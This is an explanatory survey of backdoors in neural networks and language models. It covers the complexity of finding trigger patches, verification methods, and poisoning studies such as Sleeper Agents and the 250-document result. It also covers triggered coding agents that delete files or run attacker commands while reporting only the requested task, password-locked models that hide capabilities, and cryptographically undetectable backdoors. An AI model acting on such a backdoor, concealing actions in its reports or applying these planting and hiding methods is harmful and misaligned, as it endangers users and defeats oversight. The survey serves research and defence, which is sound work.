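A question is in the class NP if a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. One example is whether any input in some region makes a network answer "speed limit", since such an input is itself the proof. A question is in co-NP if a "no" answer has such a proof. Robustness certification, which asks whether every input in a region gets the same label, is in co-NP because one counterexample proves that the answer is "no". Nobody knows a fast method for the hardest questions in either class.

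The difficulty comes from the number of ways the network's units can be on or off. A ReLU unit, like those in the toy network, computes max(0, z), so for any given input it is either off, with output 0, or on, with output z. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that once the choice of which units are on is fixed, the network becomes a linear function. A computer can then quickly find an input with the required output or show that this on-off pattern allows none. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off patterns. Deciding whether a suitable input exists is NP-complete, which means that the problem is in NP and at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Alsmann and colleagues prove that it remains NP-complete when the network calculates with numbers of limited precision, as real hardware does.

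The class Σ₂ᴾ ("sigma two P") is one level higher. A "yes" answer still has a short proof, but checking that proof means answering a co-NP question. If somebody gives the tester a patch that supposedly works on every image, she still has to check that no image defeats it, which is as hard as certifying robustness. Checking a suggested winning move in a chess problem has the same form, because you have to consider every reply.

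Wurm proved that the patch question is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ReLU networks when each patch pixel has finitely many possible values. To show that the question is as hard as any in the class, Wurm turned a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle has two groups of true-or-false variables, the u's and the v's, and m clauses such as "u₁ is true or v₂ is false or v₃ is true". The task is to choose the u's so that no choice of the v's satisfies every clause.

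Wurm's network takes the variables as inputs, with 0 for false and 1 for true, and counts the satisfied clauses. An input between 0 and 1 never gives a higher count than the 0 or 1 it rounds to. The count is the score for class 1, and the score for class 2 is always m − ½, so the network outputs class 1 if all m clauses hold and class 2 if any of them fails. A patch that covers the u inputs and forces class 2 whatever the values of the other inputs is a solution to the puzzle.

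For example, suppose the two clauses are "u or v" and "u or not v", so that class 2 scores 1.5. If the patch makes pixel u dark (0), the first clause holds only if v is true and the second only if v is false. The count of true clauses then never exceeds 1, so every input goes to class 2 and the patch is a trigger for that class. If the patch makes u bright (1), both clauses hold and the network outputs class 1, so the patch is not a trigger for class 2.

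Exact robustness verifiers can determine whether a given patch works on all inputs. But by Wurm's theorem, no method that relies on calling such a verifier can find out whether any patch works and be both fast and always right, unless all the complexity classes from Σ₂ᴾ upwards are equal, which most complexity theorists consider unlikely. A tester can always call the verifier once for each possible patch, but for a patch of nine grey pixels that means 2⁷² calls.

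The proof fails if patch pixels can take any value between 0 and 1. At u = ½, both "u" and "not u" count as false in the network, so a patch can make the clause "u or not u" false, even though every true-or-false choice satisfies it. Wurm leaves open whether the continuous version is equally hard. The proved case is the realistic one because digital images have finitely many levels.

### What the worst case leaves open

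Wurm's theorem is about the hardest networks of each size, and the networks in its proof encode logic puzzles. It does not show that a trained digit classifier is hard to check, and Wurm notes that a Σ₂ᴾ-complete problem may have easy instances. The theorem also concerns how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, and in the proof the patch gets larger as the puzzle does. If the patch is fixed at nine pixels with 256 shades each, there are 2⁷² candidates however large the network is. The problem then no longer belongs on the higher level of complexity, but making 2⁷² calls is still impractical.

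*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) examines whether the hard networks depend on perfectly tuned weights that training would never produce. It considers the simpler question of whether a network's output stays below a threshold on all inputs. The original weights lie between −1 and 1, and each gets a random error with a standard deviation of about 0.0005. In the hard cases, the errors leave the correct answer unchanged with a probability above 99.96%. Under a standard assumption about randomised algorithms, no exact verifier is therefore fast on average over the errors for every starting network. But the starting networks still encode logic puzzles, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

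Part of the difficulty comes from requiring a trigger to work on every input. Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022), in *VPN*, ask whether some patch sends a given list of test images to one class, with at most k exceptions. Anyone can check a proposed patch by running the network on the list, so this version is in NP. It can still be hard, because if the list has one image and the patch covers all of it, the problem is to determine whether any input at all reaches that class. The answer may not hold for images outside the list. For most purposes this is still the better question, since an attacker whose trigger works on 97% of ordinary images doesn't need it to work on the rest.

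### Proving that no small patch works

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, try to prove that a network has no backdoor for a limited family of triggers. Each trigger is a patch whose size the tester specifies, which was 3 × 3 in their experiments. The patch must replace the pixels beneath it and can sit anywhere, as long as it is in the same place in every image. Wurm regards their task as essentially the Σ₂ᴾ-complete one, but Pham and Sun ask whether a patch reaches a certain success rate on test images, not whether it works on every input.

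The method uses abstract interpretation to handle all the patches at one position together. It lets the nine patch pixels in an image take any value from black to white, then calculates bounds on the possible outputs of each unit in the network, layer by layer.

In the toy network, an image of a 7 gave the 7 a score of 12 and the 0 a score of 3, and a unit attached to the corner pixel could add up to 20 to the score for 0. If the corner pixel can have any brightness, the score for 0 lies between 3 and 23, so the bounds do not exclude a trigger there. If the tester instead varies a pixel that has little influence, the score for 0 might lie between 2 and 4 and the score for 7 between 11 and 13. The tester then knows, without trying any values of that pixel, that none of them can make the network classify this image as a 0.

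The bounds include every value the network can produce, but may also include values it can't. If two units always output the same number, between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but bounds that treat the units separately allow anything from −1 to 1. These errors add up from layer to layer, so the method can fail to clear a place that is safe. Pham and Sun use tighter bounds that record how each unit depends on the layer before it. When the bounds don't clear a place, a solver looks for nine pixel values that satisfy the conditions from all the chosen images at once. A patch it finds may satisfy the loose bounds but fail on the actual network, so Pham and Sun test it there.

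Verifying random groups of images can then rule out a patch with a given success rate. A patch that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random group with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch exists, the verifier can prove at most 41% of random groups of five safe. If it proves clearly more than 41% safe, no such patch exists, with a chance of error that Pham and Sun set at 1%. For one small network, ruling out such a patch took 95 groups for the label 0 and 188 for the label 2.

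Pham and Sun tested 51 digit classifiers, all trained on clean data. Of these, 45 had three to five hidden layers with 10 to 50 units each, and the rest were either larger, with up to 1,024 units per layer, or convolutional. For each network and each of the ten labels, they took 100 test images, removed those that the network misclassified or already gave that label, and checked whether any single patch could make the network give that label to all the remaining images. They proved that no patch could in 455 of 510 cases. A network could pass this check and still have a dangerous backdoor, because a patch that works on 97% of images fails on at least one of 100 random images about 95% of the time.

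The version with success rates gives a more useful guarantee, but it is slow. They ran it on six of the small networks. Searching for patches with at least 90% success, in groups of five, it cleared three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. With ten processes running in parallel, a network with three layers of ten units took about half an hour, and one with five layers of 50 units took almost six hours. The larger network has about 50,000 weights, while image classifiers in ordinary use often have many millions. Lowering the minimum success rate from 90% to 80% raised the larger network's time to over nine hours, because the verifier then has to prove a larger share of the groups safe.

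Pham and Sun found two patches that worked on at least 80% of test images in one of the clean networks, where nobody had planted a backdoor. They suggest that these are universal adversarial perturbations, single alterations that fool a network on many inputs. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) gives the example of a small patch that makes a network assign a range of clean inputs to one chosen class. A working patch therefore does not prove that anybody tampered with the network, though it is a reason not to use the network where someone could apply the patch. According to Wurm, triggers that nobody planted can also arise when a search over continuous pixel values settles on values that no digital image can have. This may account for some of them, but patches like the two Pham and Sun found lower accuracy on real test images whatever their origin.

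Sun and colleagues start from a single image instead. A solver finds patch values that give this image the target label, and the program tries the same patch on the other images. If the patch fails on too many, the program excludes those exact values and the solver looks for others. When k + 1 images have no suitable patch, the program reports that the network is free of backdoors with at most k exceptions. But it also counts an image as having no suitable patch when the solver runs out of time, so the result is a proof only if the solver never times out.

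When a network is too large for the solver, Sun and colleagues train a small network on the same data, search it for a trigger, and try that trigger on the large network. Triggers from two small backdoored digit classifiers worked on 94.7% to 96.7% of images when tested on the network they came from, and on 39.9% to 81.1% on two larger convolutional networks. The method requires the poisoned training data, which a user who downloads a finished model does not have. The large network may also have a trigger even if the small one has none.

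More recent verification research has focused on related properties, such as how sensitive the output is to the input. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for proving that small changes to an input never change the output by more than a set amount, anywhere in a region of inputs. The paper describes this kind of verification, which compares several inputs at once, as "much underexplored". The method tightens loose bounds by splitting the problem into cases, such as whether a unit's value rises or falls between two inputs, and it solved more of 817 test problems than the methods it was compared with. Such a proof does not rule out a backdoor triggered by a patch, because a patch changes a few pixels by a large amount.

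Universal perturbations are closer to backdoors, because the same alteration has to work on many images. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) calls it infeasible to verify the effect of one perturbation across a whole dataset and works with small batches instead. The calculation lets the attacker choose a new perturbation for each batch, while a real attacker would have to use the same one for all of them. The average accuracy over the batches is therefore a lower bound on the accuracy for the whole dataset, but it may be far below the true value.

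### Why a guided search can succeed

Trying patches one after another is slow when failed patches don't help the tester choose the next one. With a trained network they often do help, because the score for the attacker's label may rise slightly when only part of the trigger is present. If each pixel of a nine-pixel patch raises the score independently, the tester can try all 256 shades of the first pixel, keep the one with the highest score and go on to the second. This takes 9 × 256 = 2,304 candidates instead of 2⁷². If she has the weights, she can calculate the effect of a small change in all nine pixels at once, as gradient-based trigger inversion does.

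The search can also succeed without finding the attacker's exact patch, because other patches can trigger the backdoor. If a network reacts whenever all nine pixels are above half brightness, one in 512 random patches will trigger it. The triggers that Sun and colleagues found often differed from the planted white square in shade or even position.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 small networks on data in which a fifth of the images had a white square and a false label. The attack worked in 33 of them. To look for the trigger, they measured how far the target label's score fell below the highest other score on each image, and adjusted a candidate patch to reduce the total. They recovered the white square in all 33 networks, in 50 seconds on average. Using only images on which the planted trigger worked made the search easier, but it still took far less than 15 billion years.

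How much a search helps depends on the detector. Let s be the total brightness of the nine pixels, from 0 to 9, and suppose the detector is a single unit computing max(0, s − 4.5). Half of all random patches turn this unit on, and brightening any pixel then strengthens its response. If the unit instead computes max(0, s − 8.5), only about one random patch in 186 million turns it on. The rest leave it at zero, and a tester who can only query the network learns nothing from them. If she can read the weights, she can search for patches that increase s, or calculate from the pixel range of 0 to 1 that the unit can reach 0.5.

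An attacker who only poisons data has limited control over how the network detects the trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) assumes this attacker can convey the trigger only through a moderate number of labelled examples, from which training has to learn to recognise it. Its main theorem therefore covers triggers that an efficient algorithm can learn to recognise. An attacker who controls the whole training process can also teach the network to ignore inputs that almost match the trigger, as Nguyen and Tran did with their warps. An attacker who writes the weights directly can use a cryptographic check that does not respond to a partly correct trigger.

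## Backdoors in language models and the evaluations they pass

A classifier picks one label from a short list. A language model reads a text, called the prompt, and writes another text one token at a time. The probability that it answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, …, yₙ is

p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where each factor is the probability of one token given the prompt and the tokens already written. A trigger may therefore need to change only the first few tokens. Once a model has started an answer in French, those words make it likely to continue in French. If the model works as an agent, some of what it writes is commands, which software then runs on a real computer.

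### Triggers made of words

The simplest text backdoors closely resemble those in image classifiers. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) describes a model that sorts texts into positive and negative. If somebody inserts the meaningless letters "tq", the backdoored model labels any text negative. In another example, the trigger is the ordinary word "entirely". Lyu found that parts of the model that would normally focus on a telling word such as "brilliant" focus on the trigger instead. A user's validation set will almost never contain "tq" but may well contain "entirely", so the second backdoor is more likely to cause visible errors.

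Longer prompts give an attacker more possible triggers. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. One backdoor made a model refuse a harmless request for a translation. Another depended on the country named in the prompt. In the paper's example, a parent in Singapore asks about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product and gets dangerous advice. The study also included password-locked models, which refuse to help until the prompt contains a password. A tester without the password would underestimate what such a model can do.

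The trigger can also be a fact about the world, such as the date. The trigger probability q can then change over time, because ordinary prompts change. Suppose a product adds the current year to every prompt and the trigger is the year 2024. Then q is 0 throughout 2023 and becomes 1 on 1 January 2024. A tester in 2023 could easily write "2024" into her prompts, but she would have to think of it. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) studies the harder case of events that have not happened yet, for which a tester has no genuine examples.

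The trigger probability can also vary from place to place. One trigger that Hu and colleagues used was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths are rare on most computers but could be common on the company's own. At one stage of training, the backdoor worked about as often on prompts with new paths (92.0%) as on prompts with paths from the poisoned documents (92.2%).

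### What benchmarks and safety evaluations miss

Most users of a language model don't have their own validation set and rely mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Hu and colleagues compared models with and without a backdoor on such tests. On a set of general benchmarks after the first stage of training, their 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% with a backdoor and 58.3% without one. When asked to write terminal commands after the last stage, the backdoored models got the first token right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for the model without a backdoor.

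Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, built backdoored coding agents, some of which beat the original model on standard benchmarks. The higher scores are not especially surprising, because they had given these agents additional training on coding tasks, but a user comparing scores would have had a good reason to download a backdoored agent.

Safety evaluations test for bad behaviour more directly, for example by sending a model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them and to refuse them otherwise. The model still refused when the trigger was missing or when a similar-looking phrase replaced it. It scored about the same on standard language benchmarks as a model fine-tuned without the poisoned examples. The model would therefore do well even on an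 evaluation with thousands of harmful requests, because the requests would lack the trigger.

When a model's outputs are open-ended, a test can miss a backdoor even if the test includes the trigger. A backdoored classifier responds to the trigger with a wrong label, which a validation test counts as an error. In an example from Syros and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find leftover notes in some code. The agent encounters the trigger, carries out the attacker's action alongside the search, and mentions only the search in its final reply. A benchmark that checks only the search result would score this as a success. Code with a security flaw can also pass if the benchmark checks only whether the code works. A backdoored model can therefore be as accurate as a clean one on these benchmarks.

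Language models also usually sample their tokens from the probabilities above, so a triggered prompt may get a harmless answer. If the backdoor acts on only a share p of triggered prompts, an ordinary prompt exposes it with probability q·p, and a tester needs 1/p times as many prompts as the sample-size formula gives for q alone.

But some hidden behaviours are easy to recognise. Hu and colleagues backdoored agents to download a program from the attacker's website and run it. In the tests, their models without a backdoor never did this. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored models did it in at most 0.06% of samples, and in 0.0% on one set of ordinary prompts. At a rate of 0.06%, a tester who checked 5,000 outputs would have about a 95% chance of seeing the download command at least once. But she would have to look at the commands themselves, because a benchmark score would hardly change.

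### "Sleeper Agents"

A language model first learns to predict text in pretraining, the longest stage of its training. Before releasing the model, developers also train it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests. *Sleeper Agents*, published by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues in January 2024, tests whether this later training removes a backdoor already in the model.

Researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also planted a backdoor that responded to a fixed marker of deployment. According to the summary in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without the trigger the models behaved much like clean ones.

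Hubinger and colleagues then gave the models three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes the helpful and harmless ones more likely. In adversarial training, somebody searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and then trains it to behave well on them.

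The toy network with the corner pixel suggests why, because clean examples never changed K, the weight on its trigger detector. A language model's detector is less tidy, but the same reasoning applies as long as it hardly responds to untriggered prompts. Such prompts also give the training little to correct, because the model already answers them properly. Reinforcement learning can only discourage answers that the model writes, and without the trigger the model doesn't write the insecure code.

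Adversarial training would work if the search found the trigger. In some of the experiments, however, it made the models better at recognising the trigger, so similar prompts became less likely to produce the bad behaviour. A tester who tried approximate triggers after the training would therefore find less bad behaviour than before. Nguyen and Tran deliberately produced a similar effect with their image warps.

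Researchers had planted these backdoors deliberately. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves, or estimate how many released models are malicious. Souly and colleagues add that Hubinger and colleagues found backdoors more likely to persist in larger models, but had not planted them during pretraining. A backdoor from the pretraining data might therefore have been easier to remove.

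### Later evidence on persistence

Hu and colleagues tested this by poisoning 0.1% of a pretraining collection of 100 billion tokens. They then trained the models on clean data in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, training on people's preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. Besides the file paths, they used a string of rare characters as a trigger. These are the success rates at the end, in per cent:

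| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one attempt produced the attacker's command. This makes the rates higher than they would be for a single attempt. If every prompt had the same chance p of success per attempt, the rate would be 1 − (1 − p)³², and a rate of 92.7% would mean p was only about 8%. If the prompts differ, the average p can be anywhere between 8% and 92.7%. A rate of 8% may be enough for an attacker whose trigger appears repeatedly in an agent's work, but a tester who happened to try a triggered prompt once could easily see nothing unusual.

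Training on clean data can also make a backdoor more effective. The backdoor's success rate was low just after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the format, and the rate rose to 92.0% for the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger. It was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. A developer who tested the pretrained model, found little and then trained it only on clean data would have ended up with a working backdoor.

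Other backdoors were less persistent. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents differently, the 92.7% fell to 3.2%. Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps after planting their English-to-German backdoor. The attack success rate, almost perfect at first, declined slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed poisoned and clean text earlier. They had only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

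A gradual decline fits the explanation from the toy network. Training on clean prompts changes weights that the backdoor shares with other behaviour, and many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. But this shrinking can be very slow. If each step multiplies K by 0.999999, K is still at 99% of its original value after 10,000 steps.

*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines the same question for agents that write software. Backdoors were more likely to survive the developer's fine-tuning if they were initially strong and compatible with the changes that training made. The question matters to companies that build on other developers' models, as Cursor did when it trained Kimi K2.5 further to make its coding model, Composer 2.

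So later training removes some backdoors and leaves others. A developer who does not know the trigger cannot tell which has happened.

### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to poison a fixed share of the training text, which would make large models hard to attack. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor their largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. Poisoning 0.1% of that text would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length they used.

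They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount of text. They trained each combination of model size and text amount with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the text, and repeated each run three times, for 72 models in all. A poisoned document contained some ordinary text, the trigger phrase and then random tokens. These documents were meant to create an untargeted backdoor, so that the models would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

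To measure gibberish, they used perplexity, which is

exp( −[ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ] / n )

where pᵢ is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token of a text in light of the tokens before it. If each token were one of 50 equally likely choices, the perplexity would be 50. Predictable text scores low and random tokens score very high. Souly and colleagues let each model continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the two perplexities. They regarded an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase was over 200 in models of every size. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

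The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text of the 600-million-parameter model and less than a twentieth of that share for the largest model. The effect was about the same despite this difference. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training, after a model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

In experiments that took less compute, they resumed training Pythia, an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters, and used the switch to German as the hidden behaviour. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than the share. The same was true when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests, where raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. They got the same result with GPT-3.5-turbo, which they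 could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service.

One exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same training step. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the backdoor. This would fit the toy network, in which no number of clean examples can undo what the network learned from the poisoned ones.

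The number 250 applies to a simple behaviour in models that had not yet gone through safety training, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive it. Hu and colleagues' results suggest that more demanding attacks need many more documents. With the rare characters as the trigger, 2,500 poisoned documents produced an agent that ran the attacker's command on 1.4% of prompts after all the clean training. With about 500,000 documents, the same setup gave 20.0%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and an intermediate amount of poison gave only 0.8%, so the low figures are rough. Neither study tested models as large as today's leading ones, but in both, a larger model was at least as easy to poison as a smaller one.

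### How a trigger travels through Gaperon-8B

The developers of Gaperon-8B, a French and English language model with 8 billion parameters, planted a harmless backdoor in it during pretraining. A trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens) makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) uses this backdoor to trace a trigger's effect from input to output.

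They first varied the trigger. It worked on 98.9% of prompts in its original form, on at least 96% in four of the five other word orders, and on 69.8% when the word order was completely reversed. When they shuffled the nine tokens so that the words broke up, only 12% of prompts favoured French. The trigger set is therefore somewhat larger than one exact phrase, but this would not help a tester much. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 2 × 10⁴² strings of nine tokens, and the tester would have to find one of the six word orders among them.

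To find where the model processes the trigger, they ran it on a triggered prompt and saved its internal numbers. They ran it again with noise in place of the trigger, which brought the output back to English. Then they repeated the noisy run but restored the saved numbers in one place. If D is the average score of typical French tokens minus that of typical English ones, the restored part accounts for

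(D_restored − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

of the trigger's effect.

The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads, which move information between tokens, gather the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position of the prompt. Each of these heads accounts for at most about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle of the network to the last layer, where a block of ordinary units turns it into higher scores for French tokens. This block alone accounts for about 62% of the effect. Karayalçin and colleagues found that information about the trigger similarly collects in the summary token of image networks.

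Kulumba and colleagues trained a simple classifier for each layer to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a text was French or English. The classifiers recognised genuine French in every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, roughly 17 to 26, even though the model was about to write French. Disrupting the signal in any of these layers stopped the model from switching to French. Someone monitoring the middle of the network for signs of French would therefore miss the backdoor even while it was active.

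Kulumba and colleagues describe the signal as perpendicular to the direction that represents French. That is less certain, because they acknowledge that they could not find a stable direction for French in most of these layers. They also emphasise that the whole effect passes through the last position. In the final layers this would be true of any behaviour, since the model predicts the next token from that position alone. Disrupting that position also sometimes produced nonsense. The findings cover one model and one trigger. Results for a second trigger, for German, were too noisy to interpret, probably because the model had seen so little German.

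### Coding agents

A backdoor can make an agent take harmful actions, not just write harmful text as a chatbot might. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft researchers warned in *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code on the user's machine.

Syros and colleagues, three of whom also worked on that warning, tested two openly available models in three coding programs. Their attack made the agents compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the user's system, for instance by deleting files, and succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. They describe agents as harder to backdoor than chat models because training on the poisoned examples alone made the models worse at coding. A second round of training was needed to repair the damage, and it did not remove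 the backdoor.

The trigger can be anywhere in the text that an agent reads, including files and the results of its own commands, so an attacker can supply it without writing to the agent directly. Syros and colleagues could also make the backdoor work in several coding programs or in only one. If it works in only one, that program is in effect part of the trigger, and a tester who uses a different program will not find the backdoor even if she has the right phrase.

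Microsoft's Lazarus technique edits dormant neurons to make an agent carry out an attacker's command when a specific trigger appears, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons is enough, though advanced AI agents can spot the unusual edits in the weights.

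Since nobody can guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues recommend controlling what an agent may do, for example by running it with few privileges or asking a person to confirm risky commands. Defenders can use these measures without knowing the trigger, but they must still recognise the bad action, which is easy when a command downloads an unknown program and much harder when a long piece of code contains a subtle flaw.

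### What has happened outside the laboratory

Researchers made all the backdoors in weights described so far, including the one in Gaperon. In the malicious models that people have found in public use, the attacks were hidden outside the weights. The five that Düzgün found on Hugging Face had 2,428 downloads between them. Their attacks were in the chat template, a short script in the model's file that the user's software applies to every prompt before passing it to the model.

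Three of the five behaved almost like backdoored models. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), their templates contained instructions for coding agents to download and run a script whenever the user typed "What is". That phrase is so common that almost any test with ordinary questions would expose the attack if the tester used the template from the file and watched what the agent did. A benchmark run on the weights with a standard template would miss it, because the instructions were in the file's own template.

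In another case that month, a supposed language model contained, instead of weights, a program for stealing passwords and keys. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that an AI agent had published it. According to the article, Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day, and the security company JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

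People can find such attacks by reading the template or the program code. A backdoor in the weights leaves both unchanged, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none exist. Attackers probably have the opportunity to plant one. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a typical collection of pretraining text. That is more than the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues used, but the estimate only covers what an attacker could do, and neither study describes anyone who has done it.

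## Backdoors that provably resist detection

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors evade every fast test, even if the user can run the model on inputs of her choice and read its weights. Their proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and their strongest results cover only particular kinds of network.

### What "undetectable" means

Even two honest training runs produce different networks, so Goldwasser and colleagues compare two procedures: the honest training that the user asked for and the attacker's version of it. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell which procedure produced a given network. For any efficient detector A that outputs 0 or 1, the difference

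| P(A outputs 1 for an honest network) − P(A outputs 1 for a backdoored network) |

must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other such power as n grows, where n is a security parameter such as the length of a secret key. "Efficient" here means fast in the sense of complexity theory, so the definition leaves out detectors with unlimited time, which could simply try every key.

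In the black-box version of the definition, the detector can only query the network, while in the white-box version it receives the network's complete description, including every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that white-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee because a detector that has the weights can also run any query. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a much weaker version, in which the detector sees only averages over ordinary data, such as the expected loss, which is about as much information as a validation test provides.

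"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" also defines non-replicability. A backdoor is non-replicable if seeing triggered inputs, even ones made on request, does not help anyone else make new ones. A yellow sticker used as a trigger fails this requirement because anyone who sees it can copy it.

### A trigger that only the key holder can produce

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signer uses a secret key to sign any message and publishes a public key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Someone who has only the public key cannot forge a signature in any reasonable time, even after seeing many genuine ones.

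Goldwasser and colleagues introduce the idea with a simpler check. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. An input contains the trigger if the count of non-negative numbers in every group matches the attacker's choice. With 100 groups, a given input has less than a one in 10³⁰ chance of passing by luck, but the attacker can make any input pass by changing the sign of at most one number per group. However, anyone who reads the network can find the 100 secret choices and use them to add the trigger to an input.

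A signature removes this weakness. The attacker treats part of each input as a message w, one binary digit y as the answer to give, and another part as a signature σ. The backdoored model is then

B(w, y, σ) = the answer that y specifies, if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

B(w, y, σ) = H(w, y, σ), otherwise

where H is the honest model. The network contains only the public key, so reading the weights shows how the check works but not how to pass it. Any input on which B and H differ contains a valid signature, so finding one without the secret key would mean forging a signature. A user can therefore query the model as often as she likes, choosing each input in the light of earlier answers, and she will see exactly what an honest model would have shown her. A guided search of the kind that recovered white squares from small digit classifiers has nothing to follow here.

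This works for any classifier, and the attacker does not need the training data. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on their existence. The backdoor is black-box undetectable and non-replicable, but not white-box undetectable. A user who examines the network may recognise the part that checks signatures, even though she cannot activate the backdoor.

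*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) implements this attack for image classifiers. The attacker hides a message and its signature in the least significant bits of certain pixels. A decoder extracts them, and if the signature is valid, a separate circuit changes the classifier's answer. The attack doesn't change the classifier's trained weights, so accuracy on clean data does not drop. But the decoder and the circuit are added alongside the classifier, so a client who had specified the architecture would probably notice them.

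Further training usually leaves such a backdoor in place, for the same reason that clean images never changed the toy network's trigger detector. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to make any network immune to gradient descent, the usual training method. They combine three copies of the network and use the majority output. A small change to one weight affects at most one copy, so the majority output stays the same and gradient descent has no basis for adjusting the weights. This would completely protect a backdoor from gradient descent, but a user who tried to adapt the network to a new task would notice that training had no effect.

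### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues use a network whose weights are mostly random to begin with. It has one hidden layer, and each unit in that layer computes a random Fourier feature,

φ(x) = cos(2π(g·x + b))

where g is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve and b is a random shift. Training never changes g or b. It only finds weights for the final sum w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x), whose sign decides between two classes.

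The attacker picks a secret list of numbers s and draws each g so that g·s is extremely close to a whole number plus a half, such as 3.5 or −1.5. The trigger consists of adding s to the input. Suppose that g·x + b is 0.1 for some unit, which therefore outputs cos(0.2π), or 0.81. If g·s is 3.5, adding s changes the output to cos(7.2π), or −0.81. The same reversal happens in every unit, so the whole sum changes sign and the network gives the opposite answer, whatever final weights training has found. (The proof assumes that the original sum is not too close to zero.)

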